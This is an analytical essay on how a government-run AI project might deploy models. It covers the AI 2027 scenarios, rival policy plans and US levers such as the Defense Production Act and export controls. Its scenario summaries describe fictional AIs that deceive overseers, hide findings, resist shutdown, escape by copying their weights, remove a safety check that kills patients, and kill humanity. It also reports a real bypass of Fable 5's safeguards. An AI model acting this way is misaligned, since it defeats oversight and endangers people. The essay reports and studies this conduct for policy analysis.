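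In December, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. Access is expensive and restricted, and copies that handle secrets run on separate, more secure computers. Officials talk to Agent-5 through video calls with a charming avatar. Almost everyone with access uses it for hours a day, and those who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. A wider circle in government, business, the media and the armed forces can choose from smaller products that Agent-5 designed.

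A year earlier, defence procurement had held AI back. Kokotajlo and colleagues get past that obstacle partly by having AI start as an adviser, since a general or minister can consult a chatbot without replacing equipment or reorganising a department. They also deliberately avoid relying on superhuman persuasion. In an appendix, they say that Agent-5 uses ordinary lobbying and office politics, only very well, and that the plot would still work if it were no better at them than a typical corporate lobbyist.

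AI takes longer to reach weapons in AI 2027. During 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new drones, missiles and interceptors, and promises to deliver weapons within months that can resist them. Senior officers set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The proposed weapons include several thousand undersea drones that would follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once. Agent-5 also takes on intelligence analysis and military command after proving to be the best strategist in every war game.

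To build all this quickly, both countries create special economic zones, where the government waives red tape and AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high pay. Agent-5 gives them detailed instructions, including how to build a factory, through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones produce some consumer goods and weapons, but mostly more factories. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month.

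Kokotajlo and colleagues defend this speed in an appendix. They start with the conversion of car factories to make tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and guess that a million superintelligences could manage the conversion about five times faster. They also consider Tesla's Shanghai factory, which they estimate weighs well under a million tons. It makes about 750,000 cars a year, which at two tons each weigh 1.5 million tons. If a robot economy could likewise produce its own weight in a year, it might double in size in about a year, compared with about twenty years for the present world economy. But the estimate leaves out the weight of the steelworks, battery plants and mines that supply Tesla, and a car is much easier to make than a car factory. They expect the robot economy to buy many of its materials from the human one at first, and say they are very uncertain about the speed.

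The public gets Agent-5 in mid-2028, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) shows that it would refuse malicious requests. That finding is correct but doesn't cover the model's own plans. Many people lose their jobs, but AI advisers in government manage the change so skilfully that they are happy to be replaced. New medicines appear every week and pass through the Food and Drug Administration at unprecedented speed, which Kokotajlo and colleagues still call "excruciatingly slow". Institutions outside the special economic zones evidently still cause delays even with superintelligence available, while the zones let the robot economy grow without waiting for those institutions to change.

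In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which the AIs have designed to serve their own goals. More zones open around the world, and in mid-2030, when humans have become an obstacle to further growth, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

### The slowdown ending: safer models, but not later deployment

After the opposite vote, OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. They question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and show that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read and speeds up AI research by a factor of about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

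OpenBrain loses its lead over China as a result, and in November 2027 the president carries out the DPA plan. The heads of the five trailing companies accept what *AI 2027* calls "soft nationalization" in return for places in the merged project. They also agree not to sue and take only token payments for their computing power. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Every member can read the records of the others' conversations with the models, to stop anyone from using AI to plot against the rest. These rules don't cover consumers, who have no access to the most powerful models.

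Access to the best AI is therefore still limited to a small group, but its members can watch one another. In February 2028 OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most decisions, and the president asks it about foreign policy. Before the presidential election the committee gives both main parties equal access to the AI's campaign advice, partly on principle and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The vice president, who is also running, replies that Congress would be too slow.

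The slowdown ending does not postpone deployment much. Safer-3 sets out three strategies for dealing with China, which are to do nothing, race hard, or make a deal. The president chooses to race. Both countries announce special economic zones in February 2028, and OpenBrain starts converting car factories. Robot production is projected to reach a million a month by mid-year. In the race ending, production reaches that rate only at the end of 2028. The Pentagon has first claim on the robots.

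The delay after the vote on Agent-4 changes which model OpenBrain builds and who supervises it, but hardly changes when the public can use a superhuman one. The president announces superhuman AI in May 2028, and the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 at about the time it would have got Agent-5 in the race ending. Users do not know that the released model has instructions to improve public opinion of AI.

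In July Safer-4 negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart that includes a secret division of resources in space. It reports the full deal to the White House. Both countries start replacing their chips with ones that can run only a treaty-enforcing AI. Over the following years robots become common, most people live on a basic income or in makeshift government jobs, and everyone has a superintelligent adviser on their phone that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". An appendix leaves open whether the Oversight Committee ever gives up its power.

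### China nationalises first

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government takes control of AI research openly, while the American government does so through contract terms. In mid-2026 the General Secretary, worried about falling behind, begins to nationalise AI research. Companies at first share only ideas, but by the end of the year they are also sharing model weights and dividing up tasks. Eventually the best researchers all work in a collective led by the company DeepCent. A new Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station houses the collective's main data centre and later its researchers.

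More than 80 per cent of China's new AI chips go to this zone from the start, but half of the existing computing power stays outside the collective, much of it running services such as social-media recommendations. By August 2027 almost all of it is used by DeepCent. Nationalisation also improves security, and American cyberattacks on the zone in February do little serious damage. But nationalisation does not supply enough chips. Even with the stolen Agent-2, DeepCent advances at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the computing power.

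AI 2027 gives much less detail about who uses DeepCent's models. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese government distrusts them at first, but by June 2028 it has built them into its armed forces and takes their advice in negotiations. By then DeepCent's model has long been in charge of security at its data centres, so when the Americans propose tests of the model's loyalty, China cannot rule out that it has tampered with the results. State ownership gives the government formal control over deployment, but the government has no reliable way to check what it is deploying.

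### What the scenario argues and what it assumes

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are forecasting, and they endorse few of the decisions they describe. They think the committee was right to slow down, but they don't recommend the rest of the slowdown ending and call its technical assumptions optimistic. In 2026 they followed *AI 2027* with another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

The forecast is firmest up to the end of 2026, where it extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The case for using new models for AI research before selling them is also fairly strong. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and makes nearly a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. Moving chips to customers would greatly slow that research. But the argument depends on the size of the speed-up, and Kokotajlo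 and colleagues think the progress during 2027 from engineer-level AI to AI better than all humans could plausibly be five times slower or faster. If it took five years, customers, legislators and allied governments would have far longer to react to each model.

The political decisions in AI 2027 are less well supported. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario, which is useful evidence that the choices are believable but weaker evidence that a real president would make them. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the 6–4 vote as a branching point and do not derive it from anything about the committee's members. They concede that taking rivals' data centres could become "a huge political and legal nightmare", and avoid this by having the rivals' leaders cooperate. Governments waive regulations in the economic zones, but the scenario does not specify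 which laws they suspend or who might sue. The race with China provides a motive for all these decisions but does not establish how quickly a legislature, court or army would act.

### Later dates and more companies

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, 2027 was their single most likely year for the arrival of superhuman AI, and their median forecasts were somewhat later. They clarified this in a note added in November 2025, as readers often took 2027 to be the date by which they expected it. In July 2025 they had already pushed back their median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half.

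Their forecasts have since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The main reason for the change was faster progress in AI coding agents.

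The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (summer 2026) put actual progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's political predictions had been less accurate. China did not seem to have merged its AI projects or given heavy priority to acquiring chips, so the nationalisation that the scenario places in mid-2026 had apparently not begun. The update also says that the team's forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down. They are therefore estimates of when AI could reach each level, not predictions of whether a government would hold it back.

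OpenBrain's assumed lead of three to nine months over everyone else has also aged badly. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026), by Steven Veld, keeps the original dates but gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind. It also assumes that Agent-4 resists being shut down and that the government reacts somewhat more competently.

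In Veld's version, closer competition makes it harder to keep good models in-house. Executives argue over whether to use chips to serve customers or do research, and the side that needs revenue and investment to keep building data centres wins. In May and June 2027 the companies sell agents that can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers. A hospital network uses one of them, NeuroMorph's Neuro-2, to update the program that dispenses medicines. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the program faster, aware that this could cause overdoses, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model, and Congress requires the companies to give their models' weights to the Department of Energy for testing.

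The government eventually switches its backing from OpenBrain to Elaris. After tests in which Agent-4 and Elaris's model examine each other, the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy. By then Agent-4 has escaped, with copies of its weights hidden around the world, and in November it publishes them for anyone to run.

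To keep other governments from adopting Agent-4, the US government offers them shared use of 15 per cent of America's AI computing power and a better model than the public can buy, if they let inspectors into their large data centres. Its closest allies also get limited votes on the Oversight Committee. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4, at first only for minor tasks.

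## What do other plans for a national project assume about deployment?

Other writers on national projects have mostly described how a government might build advanced AI in far more detail than how it would use it. Several leave public access for later, and a few want governments to step in mainly to slow AI down.

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when AGI was a "Manhattan Project" away. They argued that in 1932 no amount of money would have bought the United States an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet broken the problem into parts that engineers could work on, as physicists had by 1942. They called the same stage in AI a "runway", from which a state could reach AGI within a few years by spending enough. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peak, which would have been roughly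 $80 billion a year in 2020. Levin and Maas expected governments to cooperate on AI fairly readily before the runway came into view, and then to lose interest in cooperating quite suddenly.

They also thought a sprint of this size would be beyond the private sector, but that has not held up. Five years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some of the world's most powerful corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". A government that started one now would be joining or taking over companies with many customers, so it would have to decide what happens to their products.

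### A programme with no stated users

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for US defence orders.

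The recommendation doesn't cover who would use the AGI, for what, or when the public would get it. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that it would be better for the American government to have this capability than for the Chinese government to have it, so the American government would evidently be a user.

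Companies working under contract could presumably keep selling their products, but the DX rating could still affect their customers, because suppliers have to fill DX orders before commercial ones. A lab short of chips might then have fewer left for ordinary users, even if nobody had told it to stop serving them.

The commission's choice of goal is also a little odd, because a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI may leave out the work that would produce much of the benefit. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might gain its advantage from AGI by spreading it through the economy rather than by developing it first.

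### Security agencies first

Jeremie and Edouard Harris are much clearer about the first users. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they write that a national project must develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" so that the United States can stabilise the strategic situation. They redacted part of the description. They also want the project to disrupt similar projects in rival countries from the start. Whenever it produced something that could give America more time, the government would quickly use it in offensive operations. Intelligence from those operations would then help determine what the project builds next.

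The state would therefore start deploying AI well before superintelligence existed, and would continue in small steps as the technology improved. But the Harrises think a denial capability is useless if it behaves unpredictably, so the project would have to test its methods of controlling AI before deciding what to develop. They also want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked.

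The Harrises propose an economic "offramp" that would "ultimately" put the project's capabilities into the hands of ordinary Americans without compromising national security. Their executive summary gives no date for this and no test of when it would be safe. Aschenbrenner's "initial peril" has the same gap. The Harrises interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including lab researchers and former intelligence operators. These interviews are good evidence of weak security at the labs, but they don't show that government agencies could adopt new AI tools as quickly as the plan requires.

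Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, describe a US National Project. They think the government is likely to pursue one, but that it would be too dangerous. In their version, copies of the AI first do AI research inside the project. The government then tries to turn the result into a decisive military advantage and use it to reduce AI risks from other countries, perhaps while imposing American values on them.

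Some of the failures they list could happen even if the superintelligence worked as intended. Officials might not dare to use it for fear of abuses of power, or the steps needed to secure the world might be too invasive for politicians to accept. The superintelligence might also fail to overcome another country's nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner worries about whether the government will start in time, but gives much less thought to whether it would hesitate to use the system once it had one.

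Barnett and Scher also raise an alternative in which AI systems that can take over human jobs might give their developer a large economic advantage without becoming more intelligent. The developer could perhaps then convert this advantage into lasting control. A government following that strategy would want businesses to use AI early and widely, because its power would come from what they produced. Barnett and Scher offer this only as a research question, but it shows that a national project need not keep its best commercial model to itself.

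### Boards, allies and release gates

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralised project is a good idea, and focuses on making one safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs and any expansion of what a system is permitted to do. Developers would have to make a positive case at formal checkpoints that continuing was safe. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

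The project's leaders would need to hear about problems quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, an American system for reporting urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time that critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Technical teams would have to report a worrying capability well before it reached the level that triggers a pause.

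These rules apply to internal deployment and do less for users outside the project. If the government monopolised computing power, companies might be left selling their existing frontier models, using whatever chips the project could spare, and their products would gradually fall behind.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. The partners would jointly carry out frontier training runs at highly secure facilities. They would begin with a pilot project and use its results to decide how far to increase investment. They would bring in the remaining frontier projects only after that, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Companies outside the pilot could therefore keep developing and selling their own models for some time.

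Public release is a normal outcome in Belfield's design. Under a separate proposal for domestic regulation, officials could eventually decide whether to authorise the deployment of high-risk models after independent tests. If a model failed, they could require more tests, further training or better safeguards. Other countries would get advanced chips for training models and running them at scale if they adopted regulation certified by an international agency.

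Belfield writes that building these institutions may take years or decades, so the plan is of little use to anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030. The plan also depends on frontier training remaining very expensive and easy to detect. Belfield projects that a training run in 2030 will need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, but acknowledges that there would be much less reason to build the partnership if better algorithms greatly reduced that need.

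### Using state power to slow deployment

A government that had merged the labs could stop them more easily, because it would have fewer developers to deal with. Barnett and Scher want any American national project to be ready to use this advantage by giving up the race if it concluded that its strategy was too dangerous. It would then work on the technology needed to enforce an international halt. The halt would cover the development and deployment of dangerous AI, and could last years, decades or even centuries.

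Some AI would remain in use, and Barnett and Scher give the example of narrow systems for biology and medicine. They also ask whether chips that can run models but not train them could make safe AI widely available. The list of permitted uses would grow as researchers understood the technology better. An organisation built to win a race would find it hard to decide to stop. Barnett and Scher call for warning signs, better safety tests and a clear chain of command for responding to danger, but they leave open what evidence would be enough.

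The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slowdown that keeps several companies in business. Under its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that new AI chips would go to two kinds of data centre. Inference centres, which run finished models, would serve customers much as they do now, with no extra surveillance. Slow connections between their chips would make these centres very inefficient for training. Research and training would happen in the other centres, where inspectors from several countries would make sure that developers published everything they did. Other companies could then learn the leaders' methods and catch up.

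Kokotajlo worries that several frontier companies in one country are still "a monopoly waiting to happen", since its government could nationalise them all. Plan A therefore spreads frontier development across countries and keeps its products on sale, which is close to the opposite of a secret, closed-off project.

Life would still change quickly for most people during the slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe "economic growth roughly doubling every year", with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan is a recommendation, and it assumes that the US and Chinese governments both follow it. Kokotajlo now regrets that so little happens in the story before the deal with China, and thinks serious domestic regulation would make a deal more likely.

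The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has a less drastic proposal. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. IFP suggests starting by identifying the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making AI safer or making society more resilient.

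So the same policy could slow internal deployment and speed up diffusion. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does the reverse by using its best models for research and selling weaker ones. IFP wants near-term policies that restrict existing AI as little as possible and remain worthwhile even if automated research is less dangerous than people fear.

IFP has not yet set the thresholds, though, and leaves open whether the government should influence where the freed resources go. It also reports mixed evidence on whether automated research has sped up AI progress. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

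| Plan | Who may use the system | How soon | For what | Commercial products meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | The government, by implication | Not stated | American leadership in AGI | Not stated; defence orders for AI equipment come first |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Security agencies, then the public | As each capability appears; no date for the public | Disrupting rivals, later economic growth | Public benefits wait for an "offramp" |
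| Barnett and Scher (US National Project) | The project and the US government | As fast as possible | AI research, then military advantage | The government may absorb other developers or back one of them |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The project, within limits set by its board | After safety checkpoints | National security and safety research | Possible ban in effect on new frontier models elsewhere |
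| Belfield | Allied partners, with benefits shared more widely | After a pilot; possibly decades | Peace, health and prosperity | Other developers continue until the partnership absorbs them |
| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | Customers of companies in several countries | Existing AI now, superintelligence in 2040 | Growth without a race | Continue, on separate data centres |
| IFP | Existing users and new ones | Now | Wider use, safety and resilience | Could gain chips and staff from paused research |

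### Would rivals wait for the project to finish?

The most serious strategic objection to a national project is that rivals would attack it or catch up with it before it had much to deploy. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the commission's project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers and visible to China by satellite. If the project succeeded, it might put China at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, China would be in danger too. The Chinese government would have good reason to stop the project before either happened.

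Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying on the project, then secretly tamper with its training data or weights. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre. Putting the computers underground would give some protection, but spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues also estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

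Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of those who want to race. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, rivals would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might not act against it if they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the United States would have no comfortable lead to use for safety work. It might try to hide its progress, but a project this large would be very hard to conceal.

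Better security would not solve the problem either. Rivals can copy the project's work and keep pace if their spies can get in, but they have more reason to attack it if their spies can't. Gathering everything at one guarded site also gives rivals a single target. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* recommends that kind of security, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises him for seeming to assume that America could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war.

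Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly went to war. Its designers suggest that, without an earlier treaty, deployment could look like a threat to the existence of any state not allied with the country deploying the AI. Players risk much less than real leaders do, so the game is weak evidence about how often war would follow. But it suggests that a promise about how America would use the system might matter before the system was ready.

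Aschenbrenner says the threat of nuclear retaliation might protect the data centres. Katzke and Futerman reply that America might not risk nuclear war over a limited cyberattack or conventional strike, and that a rival might count on this. Both arguments depend on guesses about what leaders would do in a crisis. Nobody has tested either argument, because the United States has had no national project for China to attack.

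The Harrises largely accept that rivals would interfere. They see a real possibility that China would wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence, steal its work, and then sabotage the lab while Chinese companies finished building superintelligence. They propose securing the project and disrupting rival ones. But American attacks would also give Beijing more reason to fear the project and to strike back.

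Barnett and Scher doubt that mutual sabotage would remain stable. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet weak enough for other states to watch and disrupt each project. If frontier training ever needed far fewer chips, a government might be able to hide it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades either. They hope the standoff would push governments to accept inspections in exchange for a lower risk of attack.

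### Could ordinary AI stay out of the fight?

Hendrycks and colleagues want to hold back only some AI. They recommend that states adopt it in their economies and armed forces, and that inspections help spare data centres that only run consumer services. Katzke and Futerman likewise think a treaty against superintelligence could leave most civilian AI alone. A superintelligence project would need unusually large data centres, and the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. Inspectors could therefore check it without learning too many other secrets.

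That separation may be hard to achieve. The automated researchers in an intelligence explosion would be already trained models, and could run on the same kinds of chips as models that answer customers' questions. Slow connections between chips would make it hard to train a new model in a data centre that serves customers, but would not by themselves stop the models there from writing code or planning experiments. If a project shared a site with commercial services, an attack on the project could also cut off those services.

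Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections would not have to be perfect, and use invented payoffs to explain why countries might agree to hold back. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, because 10 is better than 2. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because 1 is better than 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is more than one in nine.

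The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because the winner could still face war, lose control of its AI or destroy its own democracy. Aschenbrenner thinks the first country to break a ban could win outright. If winning were worth more than 10, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did, and inspectors would have to catch cheating early enough to stop it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

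Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Plan A tries to meet this objection with inspections and by ensuring that each side could destroy the data centres built under the deal if it collapsed. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much computing power makes AI research three times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times faster. If neither side could destroy the new data centres, a deal that broke down after several years could leave both countries in a much faster race than the one they had tried to avoid.

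## By what means could a government take control of a lab's releases?

Most plans for a national project assume that a government can tell a lab what to release, when and to whom. Congress has not given American officials a general power to do this. In 2026 they relied instead on purchasing contracts, export rules, the threat of invoking a Korean War statute, and requests that companies found hard to refuse. These tools worked much better for holding a model back than for getting one released.

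| Instrument | Can it force a release? | Can it block one? | Can it redirect access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | To the government, if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees | Yes, for the copies the government buys |
| Supply-chain exclusion | No | Only in government work | It sends agencies to other suppliers |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps to the government, not to the public | Indirectly, by taking computing power | Yes, towards defence orders |
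| Export controls | No | Yes, for foreigners and in practice for everyone | Yes, through licences and exemptions |
| Voluntary review and accords | No | Only with the company's cooperation | Yes, with the company's cooperation |
| Classification and clearances | No | Yes, for information the government controls | Yes, towards people with clearance |
| Shares | Only with control of the board | With control of the board, or a special veto | Only with control of the board |

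### Contract terms and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An ordinary contract governs the copies of a model that the government buys and does not affect what the company sells to anyone else. Officials can ask the company to supply a version that runs on classified computers, provide staff with security clearances, or allow the model to be used in weapons, and the company can agree or decline.

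The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". This would have overridden Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that a buyer must be free to use a technology for any lawful purpose and that private vendors should not dictate military operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop either restriction.

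Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He proposed using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, on 27 February, he designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The designation required military contractors, suppliers and partners to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, so the company stood to lose far more business than one contract.

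Anthropic filed lawsuits in California and Washington, and the two courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers had argued that Anthropic could keep secret access to Claude after installing it in a military system, but Lin found that it had no such access, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Lin also counted the DPA threat against the government, because officials had treated Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger to national security.

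On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its motives, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported Henderson's view that a contractor enforcing its restrictions honestly and openly is not the kind of risk the law covers.

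After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and could forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Lin's judgment remained in effect, and the appeals court's ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

After seven months of pressure, the Pentagon had lost a supplier and still did not have an unrestricted Claude. Ordinary customers could use Claude throughout. Excluding one lab from defence work might still influence others. Under the appeals court's reasoning, any company that builds limits into a model and argues with the Pentagon about them could lose its defence business, so the next lab has a reason to accept "all lawful purposes" from the start. The government has also proposed contract terms that would give it similar freedom with every AI tool it buys, but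 these were still only proposals in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the president two main powers over production. A priority order requires a supplier to serve the government before other customers. The president can also use an allocation order to direct where materials, services and facilities go, if national defence requires it.

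Hegseth could most easily have placed a priority order for Claude as Anthropic already sold it, while an order for Claude without its two restrictions would have had a weaker legal basis. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may turn down a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were part of those terms. The rules make a similar exception for products a supplier makes only for its own use and has not recently sold, which a lab might invoke to protect a model it had never released, such as Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. No court has settled either question for AI, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat.

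Allocation could affect the public indirectly. If the president directed data-centre capacity to defence work, a lab would have fewer chips for its customers. But before the president can use this power to control a civilian market, the Act requires a finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. Computing power might pass that test in a crisis, but a trained model is hard to call scarce, since another copy costs almost nothing to make.

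Neither power could make a company sell a model to the public. The Act also no longer allows outright seizure, because the president's power to requisition property under it lapsed in the 1950s. The forced sale of rivals' computing power in *AI 2027* would therefore need a broad reading of the allocation power.

### Export controls and the recall of Fable 5

Export controls took a frontier model off the market in June 2026. They let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a sensitive item abroad or shares one with a foreign national in the United States.

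Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

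The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the number of people with access at "hundreds of millions".

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the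 government's concerns. Anthropic's tests are fairly strong evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They do not show whether officials had reason to distrust the company's response, and Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. For a few days, the government's exemptions let selected organisations use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer Fable 5.

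The government also obtained changes to the product. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to major new models, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work ensured that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

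The legal basis for the controls is doubtful. Lutnick's letter cited powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies and to require licences for items that a foreign military intelligence service might obtain. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Companies had also relied on three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the controls lasted 18 days, much less time than such a case usually takes.

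Trump's Commerce Department has shown less interest in model weights. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported in January 2025 that a rule from the last days of the Biden administration had put export controls on the weights of certain closed models. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it. In November 2026 the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers through data centres in third countries. The rule restricts who can rent computing power but does not restrict customers' access to finished models.

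Export controls apply when a foreign person gets access to a model, so a lab would apparently need no license if only its American staff used the model. Officials could stop hundreds of millions of people from using Fable 5 more easily than they could have stopped Anthropic's American researchers from using Fable 5's successor.

### A voluntary review with pressure behind it

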